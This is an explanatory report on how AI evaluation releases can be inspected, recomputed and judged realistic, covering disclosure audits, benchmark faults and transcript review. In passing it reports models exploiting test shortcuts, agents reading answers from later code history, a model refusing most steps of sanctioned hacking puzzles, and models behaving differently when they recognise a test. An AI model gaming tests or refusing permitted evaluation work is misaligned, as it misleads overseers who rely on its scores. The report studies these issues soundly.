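# Judging whether an AI evaluation release can be inspected, reproduced and taken as realistic

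## What an evaluation release contains and what can be asked of it

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it behaves. A company, government institute or research group gives the system a set of tasks, records what it does and turns the record into a score. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that different groups run on different models. An evaluation release is everything the testers publish: the score and some or all of the tasks, code, settings, records and description behind it. Consistent practices for publishing this material are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that NIST, the US standards agency, closed in March 2026.

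A reader can ask whether outsiders can see how the score was produced, whether they can reproduce it, and whether the test resembles the conditions in which people use the system. The answers depend on which parts of the evaluation the testers published.

### One score, from tasks to headline

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that maintains puzzle tests for AI, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The report gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another.

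Both scores cover what ARC Prize calls the Semi-Private set. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a public demonstration set, a semi-private set for models accessed through a company's programming interface, and a fully private set for a competition. Holding tasks back protects against contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. It also prevents outsiders from checking for broken or ambiguous games, so they have to take the quality of the set on trust. Even when tasks are public, the release has to state which ones were run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. Without that detail, a reader comparing these scores with scores on all 500 problems would assume they covered the same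 set.

The same model can also behave differently depending on whose servers run it and which reasoning setting testers choose, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. When Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same openly available models through different hosting companies, scores differed for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short. One host, Amazon Bedrock, never received the reasoning setting for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the model performed alike at all three levels of effort. If a release omits the version, host and settings, a later tester who gets a different score cannot tell whether the model changed or the host ran it badly.

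The harness is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a stopping rule. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, which also cost less to run, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The reasoning setting explains little of the gap, since Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to none, according to TNW's news report *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI puts the effect of switching harness at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A reader who does not know which harness was used will credit the model with results that are partly due to the software.

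The environment is whatever the model acts on during the test. In ARC-AGI-3 it is the game, and in other tests it is a folder of files, a simulated shop or the open web. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts BrowseComp, whose results depend on the search service and the state of the web on the day, with BrowseComp-Plus, which supplies a fixed collection of documents. A release can include the documents, an image of the test machine, or at least a list of blocked sites. If it includes none of these, readers may not know whether the model failed a task because it was weak or because a page was missing, or whether it solved one by finding the answer key online.

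A transcript records all the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results from one run, so a reader can see how the model earned its points. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes exploited shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those. METR could not have made this correction from the scores alone. Even a complete transcript can omit information the model used. ARC Prize describes the reasoning state that its adapter carries forward as opaque, so a complete log of those runs would still leave out part of what Astra worked from.

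The grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, turns the transcript into a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) says the record of this step must include the code that extracts the answer, the scoring rule and its tolerance, the exclusions and, for a judge model, its version, prompt, sampling settings and the order in which it sees the answers. A summary table can fail to show faults in this step. For example, an earlier version of the harness used for *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) could define the test function for a programming problem without calling it, and so record a pass for untested code.

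The last step is aggregation, which combines the results into a score. If a model attempts each task several times, the testers may average the attempts, count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, or take the majority answer. *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that this choice affects what the score measures. Testers also need a rule for failed connections. Epoch AI counted them as wrong answers when it compared hosts, but normally clears them before it reports a score. Per-task results would let a reader check all this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every run already generates these results and that researchers routinely discard them once they have the total. Disclosure of the other parts is also patchy. *What Twelve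 LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) reports a mean disclosure score of 0.38 out of 1 for the papers it examined.

### Inspectability, recomputation and realism

Inspectability is how much an outsider can see of the parts that produced a score. Realism is how closely a test's tasks, environment, users and scoring match the conditions of actual use. Both come in degrees. For example, a release may include the harness but not the tasks. Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in actual use.

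Recomputation means getting the reported result again from what the testers released. The everyday word "reproducible" covers three exercises here that differ greatly in what they require and what they prove.

| Level | What the release must hold | What a match leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Re-aggregation: computing the headline figure again | The score on every task and the rule for combining them | Whether the grader scored each task correctly |
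| Re-grading: scoring saved outputs again | The outputs or transcripts, and the grader with its version and prompt | Whether the model would produce similar outputs again |
| Rerun: running the model on the tasks again | Tasks, harness, environment, grader and access to the same model version | Whether the test measures what its name promises |

*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, is a clear example of re-aggregation. Its developers recomputed all 144 scores for twelve systems from saved per-sample files, and no result moved by more than 0.011 on a scale of 100. They reused the judge model's saved ratings, though, so the check could not have caught a bad rating. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian prescriptions, makes the scoring itself reproducible. No model takes part in the scoring, so anyone who rescores the stored predictions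 gets exactly the same values. Each record is also labelled with the version of the scoring rules that produced it, and the benchmark never pools records from different versions.

In *ReproBridge* (2026), a benchmark about reproducing machine-learning papers, a score file that came with the original work never counts as a measurement. Each new score must be traceable to a specific version of the code, the hardware, the random seeds and the raw outputs. Because the aim is agreement, a result better than the published one also fails if it falls outside the tolerance. Exact replay is a stricter standard than a rerun. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a manifest recording what ran and under what settings is enough for an audit or a rerun, but exact replay requires a replay bundle.

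Some releases support none of the three levels. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* comes with summary tables and scripts but not the raw generations or per-sample scores. According to its appendix, this material is not enough for independent recomputation.

An evaluation release can have some of the three properties without the others. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) is a quiz with public questions, public scripts and a public file of every model's answers. A reader can inspect nearly all of it and recompute the results from saved material. However, the public file cuts each answer off at 500 characters and the full answers are in a cache outside version control, so a reader can re-grade only the answers where the chosen letter appears before the cutoff. The benchmark also lacks realism, because a geoscientist at work does not pick from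 four printed options.

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the older model's reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, and it is hard to think of more realistic inputs. But the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot read the test or repeat it. OpenAI concedes that developers have better access to representative material than external auditors do.

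Testers can publish all the code for a test that runs on live websites, but a rerun next month will retrieve different evidence because the web changes. Zhu and colleagues cite the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which standardises how a model searches and fetches pages but not what those pages contain. Saved answers could still be re-graded. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of long web-research tasks, plans to release its evaluator and exact judge prompt so that others can re-grade cached responses.

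Readers may be able to recompute a release's scores without being able to inspect the responses behind them. For its text-generation tasks, *EHR-Bench* exports component scores instead of the complete responses, so readers can redo the calculations but cannot see what the models wrote.

### Validity is a separate matter

A release could be inspectable, reproducible and realistic and still mislead, because its score may not measure the property it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A score can be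 calculated correctly even if the connection between any of these parts fails. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

Task 15 of bAbI, an old and simple test of deduction, shows what per-item results can reveal. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* took many models' scores on each item and grouped the items on which models tended to succeed or fail together. If the test measured only deduction, the groups should not have depended on the correct answer. Instead, all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items into another, while "mouse" and "cat" shared the third. The models seem to differ partly in which animal they tend to name. This doesn't make the scores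 worthless, and the paper describes only potential misalignment, but the problem was visible only in the per-item results and rerunning the test would not have exposed it.

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The study also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On that benchmark's held-out test set, the small model beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret images, however open the release. The results do not prove that the leading models cannot do so, because a model that can guess without an image may still use one when it is provided.

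Realism and validity overlap but are different. The International Network distinguishes construct validity from external validity, meaning whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world. A test of mental arithmetic can be valid even if it is quite artificial, but realism becomes essential when someone uses the score to predict what will happen outside the test.

### The standard depends on the claim

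How much openness, repeatability or realism a release needs therefore depends on what its publishers want to conclude. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is a comparison of the models if both ran in the same harness, or of two complete products if each ran in a harness built for it. They ask testers to declare the candidate boundary, meaning which components belong to the thing under comparison, and the condition policy, meaning whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies on purpose. Any difference between the runs that these declarations don't cover is a confound.

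A claim that one model beats another needs shared tasks, scoring, budget and harness (or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance). OpenAI's playbook cites METR as a good example: when METR moved to new testing software, it reported the change and evaluated models again under the new set-up. For Astra, the fair comparison is between its 62.7% and the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the same Standard harness. TNW reported that the comparison in circulation set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8%, and admitted that it had published that comparison too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how retained reasoning and compaction lifted Sol's results. Tripling 7.8% would still leave Sol far behind, but the size of Astra's lead cannot be worked out from 99.9% and 7.8%. Such mixed comparisons are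 easy to make because developers often borrow their rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on openly available models and found that 22 took some or all comparison scores from other reports, while only eight reran the compared models under one set-up.

A claim about the most a system can do calls for the opposite policy. OpenAI advises testers to use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ, since a weak set-up hides ability. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the release should describe such a score as a lower bound. Testers can also overstate a result by tuning the harness on the tasks they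 report, which is a form of overfitting, so the International Network wants tuning and final scoring to use separate items. Astra's 99.9% belongs with claims about maximum ability, as evidence of what the model can do with OpenAI's own memory features switched on. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to safeguards, which it says testers should challenge with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

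Forecasting how a model will behave in use requires ordinary settings and a representative sample of what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most safety tests are poor guides to how often bad behaviour will occur, because their coverage is limited and their prompts are unrepresentative. Replaying real conversations addresses this for common faults, though OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Standards for such forecasts are less developed than those for other evaluation claims. OpenAI's playbook explicitly leaves open how outside testers should evaluate a model's propensities (how it tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do), and the International Network's guide excludes propensities from its scope.

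## How much releases disclose about how a score was produced

A reader needs to know how testers produced a score to decide what it supports, and many releases leave this out. Mahdi Naser Moghadasi and Faezeh Ghaderi found two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still did not know which score to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the official harness's version label had changed in the meantime.

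*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* counts the details missing from twelve papers. Other researchers have done the same for 55 papers on multi-stage AI systems and for a database of about 100,000 published scores. All of these researchers report large gaps, but they looked in different places, and some of the details they counted as missing may be public elsewhere.

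### Five fields for one run

Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose five fields to cover what a reader needs to know about a test run: benchmark identity, harness, inference settings (how the testers queried the model), cost, and a breakdown of failures. An auditor spends about an hour reading a paper and its public code repository, and gives each field 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is disclosed. The paper's score is the plain average of the fields that apply. If a paper gets a full score, a competent reader should be able to attempt a faithful rerun.

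Deciding what counts as partial disclosure takes most of the effort. The pair had no written rules at first and had to add them by the fourth paper. One rule concerns the environment, which testers often package as a container image, a stored copy of all the software a task needs. A release can identify the image by a tag, which is a name the owner can later attach to different contents, or by a digest, which is a code computed from the contents that changes if they change. Only a digest earns full marks, and none of the eight agent benchmarks in the audit gave one.

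Another rule gives half marks to a paper that reports only "greedy decoding", which means the model always picks the most likely next token. Readers still don't know how many attempts the model had at each task, how long its answers could be or which software ran it. For models available only through a company's interface, the auditors also want the date of the run, because companies can point an old model name at a new model without telling anyone.

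The rules are just as strict about how a release describes its tasks and failures. "We evaluated on the test set" counts as partial disclosure, while "500 problems from SWE-bench Verified" satisfies the rule on subsets. A failure breakdown must have named categories, a count for each, and a link from the failures to tasks or groups of tasks, so a paragraph about typical mistakes does not qualify.

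### How SWE-bench scored 0.20

The original SWE-bench paper shows how the rules work in practice. The benchmark has a model write a patch for a real software problem, then runs the project's tests on the patch.

| Field | What the auditor looked for | What the SWE-bench paper gives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset, size, grader version | 2,294 problems and a pass/fail rule; no release tag or grader version | 0.5 |
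| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment image | A prompt template; no tools, step limit or image | 0 |
| Inference settings | Model, serving software, sampling, seed, attempts, date | Model names, greedy decoding, one patch per problem; no seed, serving software or date | 0.5 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, money | Training time for one model; nothing on the cost of the test | 0 |
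| Failure breakdown | Categories with counts, tied to tasks | Case studies without counts | 0 |

Two of these scores are open to dispute. The SWE-bench team tested models directly, without an agent harness, so an auditor could have marked the harness field "not applicable", which would raise the average to 0.25. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge this.

The half mark for inference settings is harder to defend. Under the published rules, a paper earns full marks here if it names the sampling method and the number of attempts per task, and the SWE-bench paper names both. According to the auditor's note, it lost the other half because it did not name the software that ran its openly available model. But AgentBench, a collection of eight agent environments, left out the same detail and received full marks. Consistent scoring would either raise SWE-bench to 0.30 or lower AgentBench from 0.70 to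 0.60, so individual scores from this audit are rough.

These figures also describe only the paper that introduced each benchmark, so the 0.20 does not apply to the SWE-bench scores that companies publish today. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a 2025 paper reporting a new SWE-bench result would say more about its harness, but they did not audit any such papers.

### What the averages can bear

The eight agent benchmarks average 0.38. Four older static benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K and MMLU), which ask a model for an answer or a short program and involve no tools, average 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models.

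The harness field, which applies only to agents, raises the agent average in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, although they suggest the opposite. Agent papers average 0.44 on the harness, and removing the field lowers their overall average to about 0.36. Agent papers score lower overall than the static benchmarks because of benchmark identity (0.56 against 1.00), failure breakdowns (0.31 against 0.62) and cost (0 against 0.50). They score slightly higher on inference settings.

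The auditor also scored cost inconsistently. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing power used in training, while SWE-bench reported training time and got zero because the auditor wanted the cost of running the test. If MBPP also scored zero on cost, the static average would fall to about 0.59, which still leaves a clear gap.

A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention that "one of us" argued for a lower mark on AgentBench, so there was some discussion. They think a second auditor could reasonably move two or three marks in either direction. Since one half-point change moves the agent average by little more than 0.01, disagreement on that scale would not close the gap. The choice of papers is a bigger worry, because the twelve are well known and not a representative sample of the field. They say a representative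 audit would need 50 to 100 papers.

The web versions of two agent benchmark papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, failed to load, so the auditor worked from the abstracts and the front pages of the repositories. Both received zero for their failure breakdown, though the full papers may contain one.

### Papers on multi-stage systems

*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026), published at ACL, a major conference on language technology, reports a larger audit with a second rater. It examined 55 papers, nearly all from 2022 to 2025, about systems that work in several steps. Some retrieve documents before answering, some call tools, and others feed the output of one prompt into the next. The audit looked for eight items: the prompts given to the system, the prompts or criteria given to the judge, the judge model's configuration, the document collection, the tool specifications, the intermediate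 records (such as tool calls and retrieved documents), the evaluation protocol, and randomness controls such as seeds or repeated runs.

On average, a paper fully reported 3.2 of the eight items. Randomness controls were missing from 75% of papers, and intermediate records, which make up most of a transcript, were missing from 61%. Agent papers included intermediate records more often than papers on document retrieval did, but only 29% of agent papers included them.

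The 75% figure may overstate non-disclosure, because the coding rules count a paper as missing randomness controls if its authors ran the test once without a seed. Some of those authors may have had nothing more to disclose, in which case the problem is a weak experiment rather than incomplete reporting. Pattnayak and Bhatia also coded unclear cases as missing, which raises all the figures.

The paper reports substantial agreement between its two raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the appendix shows that this figure comes from a subset of 20 papers. The appendix also gives no agreement score for intermediate records or judge configuration, so readers can't tell how reliable the 61% is. The selection of papers is also loose. It includes OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and a paper on Constitutional AI, a training method, and neither is an obvious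 example of a multi-stage system.

Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct the complete evaluation set-up for each of the same 20 papers, using only the paper and its appendix, and succeeded for two. Researchers often put prompts and settings in their code repositories, and the main audit did take linked repositories into account. The result therefore shows how little a reader can reconstruct from the paper alone, but is much weaker evidence about what the whole release contains.

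Even the two successes are puzzling, because reconstruction was supposed to require a full specification of the model, prompts and sampling settings, and the accompanying breakdown shows that none of the 20 papers fully specified any of the three.

### A count across 100,000 results

Reading papers by hand limits an audit to a few dozen. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) automates the audit. Its data come from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and public repository for evaluation results from leaderboards, papers and the logs of testing software. Each record has fields for who ran the test, the model tested, the generation settings, the scoring method and, if available, the individual outputs.

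Information about the benchmarks comes from a separate project, Auto-BenchmarkCards. It uses a language model to summarise a benchmark's paper and dataset pages, then checks the summary against those sources.

In June 2026 the database held 101,955 reported results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues sort them into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark or part of one, and a metric. GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced section of the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 would be one combination, however many reports include it.

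The system raises a reproducibility flag on a combination if any required setting is missing. For ordinary tests it requires only two settings, the temperature (how random the choice of each token is) and the maximum number of tokens in an answer. For tests in which a model acts through tools, it also requires the harness, an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The system flagged 48,698 of the 50,461 combinations, or 96.5%. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

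A result can meet this standard without a published prompt, seed or hardware description, so the remaining 3.5% may not be reproducible either.

The completeness score measures how much of a benchmark's documentation is filled in across 28 fields, including the benchmark's goal, data, scoring method and known limitations. A simple field counts as 0 or 1, while a field with several parts counts as the fraction filled in, so two parts out of four give 0.5. The score is the average over all 28 fields. The median benchmark scores 10.7%, equivalent to three filled fields.

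### Undisclosed, or not picked up?

In both measures, "missing" means that the database field is empty. The developer may never have disclosed the information, or may have disclosed it somewhere but nobody copied it into the database.

The gap in the completeness score seems to come mostly from missing summaries. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching summary from Auto-BenchmarkCards. In Reuel and colleagues' walkthrough of GPT-5, benchmarks with a summary score 93%, and those without one score 11%. Two-thirds of all benchmarks have no summary, so the median benchmark is one of them. The median score of 10.7% therefore mainly reflects that Auto-BenchmarkCards had not yet covered most of the database, and is poor evidence that benchmark developers document so little.

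No benchmark could have scored 100%, because two of the 28 fields, a link to a preregistered plan and the benchmark's maintenance status, are empty for every benchmark in the database. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, has the other 26 fields filled, which gives it the highest score currently possible. If the pattern for GPT-5 holds across the database, the mean would be nearer 40%, which gives a rather different impression from the median.

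Auto-BenchmarkCards checks whether a summary is accurate but not whether it is comprehensive, so even a high score can include fields that count as filled but omit the most important limitation.

It is harder to say how much of the 96.5% reflects a real lack of disclosure. One record that Reuel and colleagues reproduce gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o from HELM, a long-running set of evaluations. The record comes from a file of leaderboard scores and lists the harness version as "unknown". Readers cannot tell from such a record whether the HELM team published its settings elsewhere. For tool-using tests, the evaluation plan and limits are missing in 100% of cases. That figure is suspiciously round, and the paper's list of fields taken from *Every Eval Ever* has no entry for either item. The list may be incomplete, though, because it also omits the prompt template, which the main text names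 as an input.

The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking comparison. The database has scores from both the model's developer and an outside party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the outside parties' contained 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report less about their own tests. That may well be true, but the two kinds of record could also have reached the database by different routes. Logs from testing software can include the settings, whereas someone who copies a score from a company's announcement may copy only the score. An average of 0.0% fits that explanation at least as well.

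Reuel and colleagues describe the gaps as properties of the public record, which holds only if the database captures what the sources disclose. The accuracy test they report covers a different step, the matching of names. Someone could check this by taking a random sample of flagged results and looking for the missing settings in the original sources. Until then, 96.5% is best treated as an upper limit on how often these publishers left out a basic setting. Even if the sources do disclose the missing settings, people who rely on the database can't see them there.

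### When two organisations report the same score

A second report of the same score can reveal a problem that neither report shows alone. But 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark have results from only one party. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on tool-using tests, compared with 0.8% on safety tests.

Reuel and colleagues say that scores diverge if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale of 100. They give two rates of divergence, 7.2% and 51.9%, and call them equivalent. They are not, because the denominators differ:

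- The 7.2% is a share of the pairs with more than one reporting party. There are about 900 of these, so roughly 65 diverge on at least one metric.
- The 51.9% is 94 out of 181 groups, where a group is one metric for one model and benchmark, with scores from more than one organisation.

There are only 181 groups, so most of the 900 pairs apparently have no metric that the system could compare. These pairs count as not diverging, which keeps the 7.2% figure low. The 51.9% figure is more relevant to how often two organisations disagree when they report the same thing, although the 181 groups are a small and probably unusual part of the database.

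Some of the disagreements are very large. On MMLU-Pro, QwQ-32B scores 76.40 according to Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and 11.96 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. The 64-point difference is far too large to be chance and almost certainly comes from the set-up or the scoring. In another example, Llama 3.2, a family of models of different sizes, scores 20.9% in one report and 61.8% in another, but the example doesn't include the size each organisation tested.

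Wrong matches are a risk because the system has to recognize that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model, and do the same for benchmarks and metrics. In a check of 200 names of each type, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it merges two different benchmarks, it creates a false disagreement, and if it splits one benchmark in two, it hides a genuine comparison. The paper's counts of models with diverging MMLU-Pro scores are also inconsistent, with six in the text and 82 out of 172 in a screenshot of the system.

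The fixed threshold is also a problem on small tests. If a model gets about half the questions right on a 100-question test, its score has a standard error of five points, so two properly conducted runs can easily differ by more than the threshold. Reuel and colleagues list this among the limitations. The flag is therefore a reason to compare the two set-ups, not proof that either party made a mistake.

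### Full disclosure of a wrong result

These audits don't check whether a score is correct. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a paper could earn full marks despite using the wrong benchmark or a model whose training data contained the answers, and that a paper marked 0.20 may describe careful work. They found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, which is weak reassurance because the auditor had no run logs to compare with the papers and repositories.

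Even a complete set of fields would not reveal a broken task, which someone has to find by reading the tasks, or a result that can't be reproduced. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a standard file for recording the five fields and a small program that checks its format, but the program will accept a temperature as implausible as 999. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, so their system gives no grades or pass marks.

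The averages also hide which information is missing. In the five-field audit, a detailed table of failures counts as much as the whole description of the harness, so a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. But a tester who wants to rerun an agent needs the harness and can manage without the table. For a claim that one system is cheaper than another, the cost field matters most. Moghadasi and Ghaderi publish the separate field scores next to the average, and these are more useful for judging a particular claim.

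Much of the missing information would take little work to supply. Moghadasi and Ghaderi made two open-source harnesses save their settings to a file at the end of each run, with additions of about 30 lines. Leaderboard operators could ask for this file with every submission and show which fields are filled. Some gaps would remain, since a run date helps only if the company that hosts the model also publishes when it changed which model the name refers to.

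## Finding faults by reading tasks, graders and transcripts

In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI published the results of checking three prominent benchmarks for broken tasks and faulty grading. They found faults in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified problems, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, and 42% of FrontierMath problems.

### Tests that reject correct code

In SWE-bench Verified, as in the original SWE-bench, the model doesn't see the tests used to grade its patch. Developers of the open-source projects wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them.

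OpenAI made the Verified set in 2024 to remove such problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

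In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for a problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. The original fix for one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, addressed three separate issues, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the audited problems had miscellaneous faults.

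The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones o3 kept failing. Faults were most likely there, because a test that rejects correct code makes models fail. The figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. If OpenAI's verdicts are right, at least that share of the full benchmark is faulty. The other 362 problems can't be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but some of their tests may be too lenient. An audit of failures is poorly suited to finding lenient tests, because those tests let wrong code pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. It examines 150 runs, all scored as failures, from five benchmarks in which models operate websites and other software. It can therefore estimate how often graders failed a good run, but not how often they passed a bad one.

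Anyone could have found these faults, because the problem descriptions, tests and original fixes are all public. A reader can still check the pylint and SymPy examples against the code. Finding the faults took labour and knowing where to look. Three engineers reviewed each problem in 2024 and missed them. The 2026 reviewers used o3's repeated failures to decide where to look.

### Checking the replacement

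OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two further reviews:

- AI agents inspected each project's code, ran tests and studied how the attempts had failed. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
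- Five engineers examined each flagged task. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the deeper review, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. It could also be too high, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, although they formed a view of each one before reading the automated analysis. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken and how many faults the filter misses.

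The two reviews also disagreed about what was wrong, most of all about lenient tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. Engineers chose these as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agent review. Lenient tests raise scores while overly strict ones lower them, so a reader can't correct a published score by adding or subtracting 30 points. The best models already passed 80.3% of the public tasks, but by either count only 66–73% of the tasks are sound. The models must have passed some of the broken ones, whether by guessing unstated requirements, benefiting from lenient tests or remembering the original fixes.

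Outsiders could also have done this audit, at least for the public tasks. They would have needed model attempts as well as the tasks, because the filter and the agents both relied on those attempts.

### Errors in problems that outsiders cannot read

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. If the problem is badly stated or the reference answer is wrong, the grader can mark correct mathematics wrong.

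In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4, the hardest group, lost seven of its 50 problems and had another 12 corrected. The May figure counts only problems with fatal errors, while the June figure counts every problem Epoch AI corrected or removed, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the AI-assisted review missed.

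Outsiders had almost no chance of finding these errors because Epoch AI has published only twelve problems and normally reports scores on the private ones. Besides Epoch AI and the mathematicians who wrote and vetted the problems, the obvious candidate to find the errors was OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Even if all the problems had been public, outsiders might have missed the errors, since SWE-bench Verified had been public for eighteen months when OpenAI published its count.

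### What transcripts add

Transcripts show whether a task went wrong in the ways a reader of the task might predict, and they also reveal failures unrelated to the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which scores came out too high or too low. Some coding agents scored too high because they found the answer in later versions of the code, which were still in the project's history. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. NIST (2025) has urged other evaluators to search their transcripts for cheating and share what they find.

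Reading transcripts changed the meaning of a score in a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study, described in UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles. About 30% of the transcripts from one anonymised model, B4, were unusually long, with around 800 messages each. UK AISI staff examined these transcripts and found that 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this text in the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

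The transcripts showed that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts at those puzzles, so its low pass rate does not show that it was unable to solve them. They also showed that two other models barely used their reasoning mode even though the testers had set it to "high". Only AISI could have discovered this, because the puzzles are private.

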